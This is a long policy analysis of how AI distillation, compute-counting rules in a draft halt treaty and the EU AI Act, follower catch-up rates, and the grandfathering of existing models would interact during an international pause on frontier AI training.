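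A follower may need far less data than that. At the draft's assumed speed, Muennighoff and colleagues' 26-minute run on 1,000 reasoning traces used about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.25% of the reporting line. If the 800,000 examples behind DeepSeek's distilled R1 models averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter student used about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 8% of the line.

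### Building a student from scratch

A follower without a good base model also needs compute for pre-training. A student with 40 billion active parameters takes 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, so the draft's absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP is enough for about 4.2 trillion tokens, or 28% of the text DeepSeek-V3 trained on. With only 10 billion active parameters, the student could train on almost 17 trillion tokens, but it would have much less capacity to store what it learned.

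Distillation can produce a better student from a small compute budget like this one. Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion teacher-generated tokens is nearly 10% of 4.2 trillion tokens. Generating all 4.2 trillion with the 200-billion-parameter teacher would take 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the whole cap. It is uncertain how much better the student would be, because most of the evidence on distillation comes from students that had already finished ordinary pre-training.

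Developers near the frontier already have their own models, and everyone else can use open-weight models. Retraining one of these would probably be the better choice, even under the draft's tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the treaty. That limit would allow about 420 billion training tokens for the 40-billion-parameter student.

### What the MIRI draft counts

The draft counts only computation that optimises a model's parameters. Generating text does not change any parameters, so the teacher's computation in the base case appears not to count. The follower would count 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP and would not have to report anything.

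Keeping only the best answers widens this gap. Suppose the teacher wrote ten answers for every one the follower kept, and the follower still trained on 32 billion tokens. Writing all the answers would take the teacher 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the draft allows for post-training, but the count would stay at 7.7 × 10^21.

On-policy distillation is harder to classify. With the models in the base case, generating the student's attempt takes about 80 billion FLOP per token, scoring it with the teacher takes 400 billion, and updating the student takes 240 billion. All three steps happen inside one process that optimises parameters, so an inspector could reasonably count all 720 billion. If the follower instead bought finished text from the same teacher, only the 240 billion would count. Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because the draft has no rule on whether the FLOP used to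 generate the student's own attempts count.

Scher and colleagues propose that developers count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so calculating in lower precision would not reduce the count.

It is less clear whether the limits apply to a series of small runs. The draft caps "any training run", and its articles on training have no rule for adding runs together. A developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on the same model, a total of 9 × 10^22, on 16 H100s in about 66 days without reporting any of them. One could argue that the runs form a single process with pauses, but that is less convincing if the developer tests the model and collects new data between runs, and even less so if different developers each improve the same open-weight model.

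Other parts of the draft partly address this. They bar researchers from developing training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds" and developers from moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring. Inspectors can also ask for a declaration of the work done on any larger cluster, which might reveal the pattern. But splitting up ordinary fine-tuning requires no new method, and nobody would monitor a cluster of 16 chips.

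### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act counts compute more broadly, although its purpose is different. A developer whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP generally has to evaluate the model, manage the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to Recital 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble.

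Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, a developer should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute the teacher uses to generate synthetic data that is not public. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It must also add the compute that went into any existing weights it starts from.

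The developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, because the European Commission's annex excludes the training of parent models in distillation. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), an early legal summary, describes the opposite rule, but the annex is the better authority.

In the base case, the student and teacher together add about 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP. If the student began as a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its total rises by less than 1% and stays below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission's method counts more of the compute used in distillation than MIRI's does, but a student can still come close to matching a teacher trained with much more compute without crossing the threshold.

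The method also has two practical weaknesses. First, a customer who buys answers through an API doesn't know how large the teacher is, so they can only guess how much computation the answers took. The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30% in the developer's best judgement, but a customer could hardly promise that for a closed model. Second, developers needn't count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. If somebody posts a large set of teacher answers online, a developer who trains a student on them therefore counts only the student's training.

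### The case that distillation is a loophole

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined several ways to gain capability without crossing a training threshold. They looked at the AI Act and an American executive order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines and found that neither law addressed the reuse of one model to train another.

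Two reinforcement learning techniques are related to distillation. In kickstarting, an agent that has already learned a task demonstrates it to a new one, which may end up better than its teacher. One experiment needed 9.58 times fewer training steps than training from scratch. Reincarnation uses earlier agents to train a new one quickly. It has cut the compute needed to match the earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass that agent by a factor of only 2 to 5.

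Developers could get around a compute threshold by using distillation to make a model below it perform like one above it. They could also train a large teacher, never release it, and sell only a student small enough to avoid the rules. Nobody could legally train a new teacher like this during a halt, but a company might already have an unreleased one.

Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that these techniques can save up to about tenfold in compute, and they propose two remedies:

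- apply the full rules to any student whose teacher was above the threshold
- lower the threshold for students by the amount of compute that distillation saves, which would mean roughly tenfold

The tenfold figure is a weak basis for a treaty limit, at least for distillation. It rests partly on some students being about ten times smaller than their teachers, but smaller students usually perform worse too. When the researchers compared distilled and ordinary models of equal performance, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure savings.

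They also recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several added together. The figure comes from a scaling law, which implies that a model needs about 14.4% more compute to reduce its prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can detect with confidence. The threshold is a sensible way to catch a developer who continues pre-training under another name, but it would miss most distillation. The base case uses about 0.3% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and even the longest exchanges in the table raise that to only 3%.

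Extra inference is another way around a threshold, because a model can produce better answers by making many attempts at each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. Beyond that, the gains usually flatten outside mathematics and coding. A follower could make the improvement last by training its student on the better answers.

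### What each repair would cost ordinary users

Compute limits don't directly affect people who only run small models, because they train nothing. They would notice a stricter rule mainly if it stopped companies from making good small models. Hobbyists who fine-tune models are also far below the limits. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, or 1/20,000 of the reporting line. Small companies and university groups that build their own models are the most exposed.

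Counting the teacher's inference would bring the base case to 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, so the follower would have to report the run and allow inspections but could still go ahead. Hobbyists would be unaffected. If the teacher wrote all 10 million tokens in the example above, the count would rise about tenfold but still be 1/2,000 of the reporting threshold.

Counting the teacher's computation would affect makers of small models most, because the teacher's share of the total grows as the student shrinks. A student with 3 billion active parameters uses 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP to train on 100 billion tokens from the assumed teacher, which uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate them. Counting both would move the project from needing no approval to needing inspectors. For the rule to work, companies that sell access to models would have to disclose how much computation each answer takes, or the treaty would have to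 set a standard FLOP count per token.

**Counting part of the teacher's training.** A rule could count some of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, because the student benefits from that training. But there is no obvious share to choose. For a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, even 1% would use up the draft's entire limit of 10^24. Unless the share depended on use, the same amount would count against a student that learned from a thousand answers and one that learned from a billion. The rule would also be hard to apply fairly, because the web is full of AI-written text. A hobbyist who fine-tuned on a public dataset could break the treaty without knowing that a frontier model had written some of it. This is the worst of the repairs for ordinary users, and the Commission's decision to leave out the teacher's training seems right.

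Applying Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold reduction to the draft would cap new student models at 10^23 FLOP and the retraining of older models at 10^22. Reporting would begin at 10^21, which 16 H100s reach in about 17 hours. The base case would still be legal, but only with inspectors present. A small company fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model could use about 24 billion tokens before it needed approval, which is enough for most purposes.

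The larger problem is deciding which models count as students, now that many developers use some synthetic data. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP or more by July 2025, and possibly another 126. A rule covering every model that had seen a teacher's output could reach most new models of that size. It would still miss a run like Muennighoff's unless the limit were lowered to around 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about seven hours of work for a single H100. Inspectors would then be supervising many students and hobbyists.

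The other remedy is to apply the full rules to every student of a large teacher. This is reasonable when the rules require reports and tests. In a halt, however, the main rule is a ban on training above the cap, so a student of any size would be illegal if its teacher was trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, as all the leading models were.

**Adding successive runs together.** A treaty could give each model a running total of all its training since the treaty began, including training by earlier owners. This would prevent a series of small runs from escaping the cap. Most hobbyists would add little to the total, but they would inherit the totals of models they downloaded, and might not be allowed to fine-tune one that was already close to the limit. Somebody would also have to keep the records. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted over a million models on the sharing site Hugging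 Face, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

A relative limit would be easier on small users. The EU uses one to decide when a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. But a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 130 times what the student uses in the base case, so a similar rule in a treaty would do little to restrict distillation.

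MIRI's draft treaty already controls training runs above 10^22 FLOP more directly, by requiring the inspectors' approval. Developers must hand over all their training code, give inspectors supervised access to all the training data, and estimate the run's FLOP in advance. The inspectors check the code against the draft's list of approved techniques. The treaty's technical body can also ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying.

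The list is meant to keep new algorithms out. MIRI has explained that monitored runs could use methods from before the treaty but not later ones. Distillation is an old method, so it would presumably be on the list unless the technical body, which writes the list, left it off. The body could also allow distillation only from weak teachers, or only for particular uses such as medicine.

Inspectors who read the training data could find signs of distillation that a FLOP count doesn't show. A thousand hours of a frontier model's reasoning about AI research would look suspicious in a dataset of any size, and the draft's commentary suggests that reviewers check for training on dangerous tasks like this. Textbooks and web pages that a teacher model had rewritten would be harder to spot because they may look like ordinary text, so the developer would have to say where they came from.

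Small companies would mainly face delay and some loss of privacy. A 7-billion-parameter model crosses 10^22 FLOP after about 240 billion training tokens, so anyone who pre-trained a useful small model would probably need both governments' permission and would have to show them the training data. If the technical body also banned distillation, new small models would be worse, since their makers rely on text written by teacher models, though people could keep using the old ones. Hobbyists would avoid these restrictions, but so would a follower that distilled a narrow skill in a run of 10^20 FLOP.

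## How fast the gap closes when the frontier stops moving

How long a follower needs to catch a halted leader depends on the size of the gap and on how fast the follower keeps improving. Suppose the leader's best model scores G points above the follower's on some scale of ability, and that the leader gains L points a year and the follower gains F. After t years the gap is

gap = G + (L − F) × t

The leader's rate of progress, L, and the follower's rate, F, are now about equal, so the gap between them, G, changes little. If a halt stops the leader completely, L becomes zero and the gap closes after G/F years.

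The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models scored an average of 8 points below the best closed ones on this index. Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for followers because many of the leading ones come from Chinese developers with much less compute than the American leaders. Epoch AI puts the frontier's recent progress at about 15 points a year. A follower that kept improving at that speed would close an 8-point gap with a halted frontier in about six months. If the cap slowed it to a third of that speed, it would need about 19 months.

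The four-month lag in the title comes from a lenient test, in which Edwards and Emberson count an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

A halt may not stop the leader completely. Under MIRI's draft, the leader could still post-train its existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP and get better answers from them by using more compute for inference. Even slow progress by the leader makes a large difference to how long catching up takes if the cap has also slowed the follower.

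| Leader's gain (points a year) | Follower's gain (points a year) | Time to close 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 months |
| 0 | 5 | 19 months |
| 2 | 5 | 32 months |
| 5 | 5 | Never |

The follower may also slow down as it gets closer, as in Gan's model of diffusion. If its speed fell in proportion to the gap, the gap would halve at regular intervals and never reach zero. A follower that began by closing the gap at 15 points a year would be within one point of the leader after 13 months, and one that began at 5 points a year would take a little over three years.

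### How far behind followers are

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is at the short end of the published range. It had previously found an average of three months on the same index for the period up to October 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own combined measure and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a lag of four to eight months based on external data and says the gap has narrowed over two years.

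The institute has also measured the lag on hacking skills, which matter more to a halt than average ability does. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The testers also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they think would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

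That narrowing may not last. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and the institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* lists a cyber lag of six to seven months in October 2026, and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

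A model can look level with the frontier on one skill and far behind on another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. American officials had been relying on estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the same model performed significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain this. That is unproven, though it would fit with how student models tend to improve mostly on the kinds of question their developers collected.

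A lag in months can also understate how much a follower would have to catch up during a halt. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another average of benchmarks, and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. The lag was short because the closed frontier had only recently jumped. A halt that began just after such a jump would leave followers with more to catch up on than the average lag implies.

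Benchmarks may make followers look closer than they are for other reasons too. Edwards and Emberson can score only models that the public can use, and leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest ones. Developers also train towards well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for open models to keep their questions secret, and a poor host can lower a model's score. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did little to bring out their best performance.

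If the true gap were 16 points instead of 8, all the times in the table would double. The follower gaining 15 points a year would need 13 months, and the follower gaining 5 points a year would need more than three years.

### Training a new model under the cap

The gap model takes the follower's speed as given. For a follower that wants to pre-train a model of its own, that speed depends on how quickly researchers reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given ability. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, and the target model took C FLOP to train, then a run of 10^24 FLOP can match it after

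T = ln(C / 10^24) / ln(r) years

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run in Epoch AI's table, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap in MIRI's draft. The table below gives the waiting time for Grok 4 and two other models at three published rates of improvement, counted from each model's release. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model to match | Index score | Training FLOP | Multiple of the cap | Years at 3× | Years at 16× | Years at 60× |
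|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Grok 4 is a misleading target because its score can be reached with far less compute. Epoch AI thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher six and a half months later with about a ninetieth of the FLOP, and GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth. A follower that only needed to match the ability of late 2025 could therefore do so much sooner than the 500-fold figure suggests.

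Epoch AI gives no compute estimates for the newer leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored between 156 and 159 in April 2026. Nobody outside the companies can therefore do this calculation for the models a follower would want to match in a halt. Training them may have taken more FLOP than training GPT-5, which would make the wait longer.

### Where the estimates of efficiency come from

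The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. It starts from a scaling law for L, the model's error in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. To measure progress, the study replaces N and D with "effective" values that grow over time:

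N_eff = N × exp(a × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model and Y₀ is a reference year. If a later model predicts text better than an earlier one with the same N and D, the difference counts as an improvement in methods, and a and b are the yearly rates of that improvement. The study covers only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and almost all the distillation that followers do now.

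The faster rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses a more direct method. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it lists the models that set a new record for reaching that score with the least training FLOP, then fits a line through those records. The slope gives the yearly reduction in training FLOP. The median reduction was 16-fold, and a weighted average on a logarithmic scale was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

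One slope was only about twofold a year and another was about 30,000-fold. The steepest began with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level about a week later with far less compute. Researchers had clearly not improved their methods that much in a week. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both known for heavy use of compute, were driving the result. When MIRI's analyst removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection.

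The method compares models on recent benchmarks, which favours recent models. It also scores reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent saving in training compute comes from using more compute for inference. Allowing for such problems, MIRI estimates a rate of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold. Matching Grok 4 under the cap would take two years at the central rate, nine at the low end and just over one at the high end.

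Several other estimates are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of about three- to fourfold a year, including a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range from several-fold to tenfold or more, and changing the statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

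A forecast in MIRI's post could help settle the matter. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 after training with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The post predicted that within a year somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic predicted about 3 × 10^23. Both numbers are well below the draft's cap. Artificial Analysis has since rescaled the index, so a fair check would mean scoring the old and new models on the same version.

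### How much of that speed is already distillation

Some of the 16- or 60-fold saving behind MIRI's rate already comes from distillation, so adding a further saving for distillation would count part of it twice. The analysis deliberately includes distilled models, on the grounds that developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can.

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes to AI progress. In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis but got similar results when they included them. Distillation might contribute little, or the researchers might not have been able to identify the distilled models, since developers seldom publish what they trained on. Epoch AI now suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data and relatively little from better algorithms. Better data can come from a strong model's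 answers, but also from careful filtering and human-written examples.

Distillation from a fixed teacher also gives only a one-time compute saving, whereas the published rates compound every year. Suppose it cuts the FLOP needed fivefold, in line with Epoch AI's rough guess of a several-fold saving. At a threefold yearly rate, which includes almost no gains from distillation, the wait to match Grok 4 would fall from 5.7 years to 4.2. To save more, the follower would need a better teacher or a better method. From 2023 to 2025, followers got better teachers every few months, but a halt would stop new ones from appearing. MIRI's rates would then probably fall, though it is hard to say by how much.

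A commenter on the MIRI post was reassured that distillation might be involved, since cheap training that depends on expensive models can't reach a new level of ability until somebody has paid to train a model at that level. This is little reassurance during a halt, because the expensive models already exist.

### Starting from an open-weight model

If the halt leaves open-weight models in use, a follower can catch up faster by downloading one and improving it than by pre-training a new model. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later, and it scored 159.4. By downloading Kimi K2.6, a developer that had never trained a large model could have started that week about 8 points behind the frontier.

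The time needed to catch up then depends on how fast the follower can improve a model without much more training compute. In Epoch AI's table, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 have the same estimated training compute, 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but GLM-4.7 came out 12 weeks later and scored 3.2 points higher, a gain of about 14 points a year. In the same table, DeepSeek gained 4.3 points in the six months between its updated R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, or about 8 points a year, while its estimated compute rose only from 4.0 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At those speeds, an 8-point gap would close in 7 to 12 months.

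These are only two cases, the margins of error on the scores overlap, and both took place while teachers were still improving. The limit on post-training in MIRI's draft might slow a follower further. DeepSeek's increase of roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP is twice that limit, if the estimates are accurate enough to subtract. Public estimates also tend to leave out post-training. MIRI's analyst thinks it was under a tenth of pre-training compute for most models in the period, but a tenth of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would still be four times the limit. Assuming that a cap cuts a follower to a third of its speed is a guess, but it doesn't look extreme.

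### Which ways of keeping up survive a halt

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI considered three ways poorer companies could keep up: inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. It argues that each one closes a gap only if it helps them more than the leaders. In ordinary competition most don't, because a leader that learns the same method can use it in a larger training run. A compute cap changes this by preventing the larger run.

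Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies can invent better methods faster than richer ones. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, the richest can pay for the best researchers, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute as training runs grow. Under a cap, much of that advantage would disappear because nobody could run the largest experiments. The effect on the overall pace of invention is less clear.

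Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how far a compute cap would slow invention. He added up the FLOP in the original papers' reported experiments for 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. The paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible amount, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. A limit of eight H100s, half the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. So would a limit on total FLOP equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

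However, the compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so a real research programme uses more compute than they suggest. But researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop the poor ones earlier. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. In his later paper he says that governments would probably need to limit research as well to hold AI back for more than a few months.

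Epoch AI gives two examples of how quickly others can copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Open models had earlier needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

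Epoch AI's main objection to copying is that the leader advances further during the months a follower spends on its own training run. That objection mostly wouldn't apply during a halt. Followers could gradually learn what the leaders knew when the halt began, as researchers changed jobs or reconstructed methods from published hints. There would be fewer new secrets, and the draft's list of approved techniques could keep followers from using some existing ones in large runs.

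Epoch AI already thinks that training on the leaders' outputs helps poorer companies the most. A halt weakens this method the least, provided followers can still access good teacher models. It takes little compute and needs no new inventions. Followers would mainly lose the stronger teachers they could have learned from later.

### A crowded frontier

A halt would also let more developers into the leading group. Caputo (2025) made this argument about a technical limit in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, written when companies seemed to be running short of training data. If pre-training stopped producing better models, he argued, the leaders would no longer need ever more chips, so chips would get cheaper and rivals could afford to reach the same level. Researchers would leave the big companies to start their own, and investors would spread their money over many small firms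 because no single company would have a predictable lead.

Caputo presented this as one possible future, and so far it hasn't happened, because reasoning models have kept scores rising. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored about 129 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. But a legal limit would create the ceiling he described, and other developers might crowd in below it sooner. Under MIRI's draft, a run at the cap costs only about a million dollars, so newcomers could enter without waiting for cheaper chips. Inspectors could track developers whose runs were large enough to report, but not the many small teams below that threshold.

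Caputo also says the crowd might not form, because a new scarce resource, such as chips for inference, could replace pre-training compute. A halt would leave inference legal, and the largest companies would still own most of the chips. Epoch AI points out that these companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, an advantage it expects to matter much more in a few years. If the halt allowed that research, the leaders could keep improving their old models within the cap, and the followers would again be trying to match models that kept getting better.

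## Grandfathering: which existing models may stay in service

A halt needs a rule for models that already exist. Exempting them from all or part of the halt is called grandfathering. The terms of the exemption determine which models can still serve as teachers and whether their owners may keep improving them. Negotiators have roughly four choices.

| Treatment of old models | Supply of teachers | Users | Inspectors |
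|---|---|---|---|
| Fully free | Every teacher stays, and owners can keep making theirs stronger | Lose nothing | Can't treat a large training run as a sign of cheating |
| Use allowed, further training limited | The same teachers stay, improving slowly | Keep their services but get smaller updates | Must tell training apart from inference |
| Use allowed only at monitored sites | Closed teachers stay, and inspectors can see how owners use them | Keep most services but can't host large models privately | Must find and watch every site able to run the models |
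| Withdrawn or deleted | Followers lose closed teachers but keep open-weight copies and saved answers | Lose their services | Can see a public service close but can't confirm deletion |

Leaving existing models unrestricted would defeat the halt, because a developer could keep training last year's model indefinitely. Deleting them would harm users the most, and, as explained below, inspectors couldn't confirm the deletion. Serious proposals therefore allow some uses and restrict the rest.

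### The exemption in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft combines monitored sites with a 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training, which it defines to include any further training of a model that predates the agreement, whatever stage the model had reached. If a company had spent 5 × 10^25 FLOP on an unfinished pre-training run when the treaty began, it could presumably add only 0.2% more, because the partly trained model would count as an existing one.

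The cap is very tight for large companies. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would use up 10^23 FLOP in about 17 minutes at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The draft therefore needs continuous monitoring, because the data centres that run old models for customers could break the treaty in an afternoon.

A developer who starts from scratch after the treaty begins may use 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the owner of an old model may use to retrain it. The lower cap makes sense for a frontier model, which starts so far ahead, but looks odd for an old model trained with 10^21 FLOP, whose owner would do better to start from scratch. Scher and colleagues were mainly thinking of models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP. The treaty couldn't stop people using those with published weights, but the researchers thought it feasible to stop anyone modifying them heavily.

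Operators at the monitored sites would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the declarations. The treaty's technical body could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a data centre with slow connections could run a large model but not train one. If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and the services running on them would stop.

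None of this restricts using one model to teach another. A model that writes a million worked solutions for a student model is doing ordinary inference, which the draft doesn't count towards any limit and which slow cables would not hinder.

The draft also has three gaps in how it treats old models. It requires a register of chips, updated every 90 days, but no register of models. It lets the technical body test models that come out of declared training or post-training, but not an old model that nobody retrains, even though Scher and colleagues themselves warn that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. Finally, no article stops an owner from publishing the weights of an old model during the halt, which would let every follower distill from it indefinitely.

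### Why nobody can withdraw a model for certain

Monitored sites lose much of their purpose once an owner has published a model's weights, because the model can then run on unmonitored hardware. The draft leaves up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Together they have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, just about enough for even a one-terabyte open model.

That cluster could run a useful teacher model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters. At the draft's assumed speed, it could generate the 32 billion tokens of the earlier base case in under two days. Real inference is slower because moving data in and out of memory takes time, so a few weeks may be a safer guess. A patient follower could therefore keep a private teacher that is never inspected.

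Barnett thinks authorities might still contain a model if its weights had reached only a limited group, because they could step in before the weights spread further. Even then, it would be extremely difficult to show that nobody had made another copy.

Deleting a closed model has the same problem. Even if a developer kept tamper-proof logs of every copy made during training, a rival government would have reason to doubt them. Barnett points out that an attacker can sometimes recover weights by measuring signals the hardware gives off, and that this would be easier for the developer, which has physical access to the machines. Someone might also have copied the model before monitoring began. Barnett therefore thinks that creating a dangerous model should at least trigger inference monitoring at its developer, with continued surveillance for leaks.

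An order to withdraw a model would therefore cut off customers and followers, since anyone can check that a public service has closed. The owner would lose revenue but might keep exclusive use of the best teacher model in the world, because nobody could check that it had stopped using the model in private.

Withdrawing a model also does nothing about the answers people have already collected from it. Reasoning traces are text, so anyone with a copy can train on them years after the model is withdrawn. Public datasets already contain billions of tokens of these traces.

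### Whether existing models are safe enough to keep

Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models on the condition that those models are not "catastrophically dangerous". A model falls into that category if any one of these is true:

- it can directly cause catastrophic harm
- it can substantially help in developing a system that causes such harm
- somebody could modify it to cause such harm
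- somebody could modify it to help develop such a system

Because of the conditions about modification, a company can't pass the test by showing that its model refuses dangerous requests. The owner, or anyone who steals the weights, can train the refusals away. Inspectors would also have to consider what the model could do after the 10^23 FLOP of further training that MIRI's draft allows.

A model can help in developing a harmful system by serving as a teacher for distillation, but taking this into account probably wouldn't change many decisions about which models may stay in service. Students seldom surpass their teachers by distillation alone, so a teacher with dangerous students is usually dangerous itself. Barnett worries most about models doing AI research, because a model that can might produce better methods through inference alone.

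In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged existing models safe enough to run, but it is harder to judge the strongest models of 2026 safe enough. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, the first of its models to reach that level. In April 2026, UK AISI had already seen some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

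The evidence on other dangers is weaker. In explaining its FLOP limits, MIRI's team noted that AI companies had begun saying they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological and chemical weapons. That doesn't show that the models give such help. The team had only anecdotes of models significantly speeding up AI research inside the companies, though it thought models might plausibly do frontier research on their own within a couple of years.

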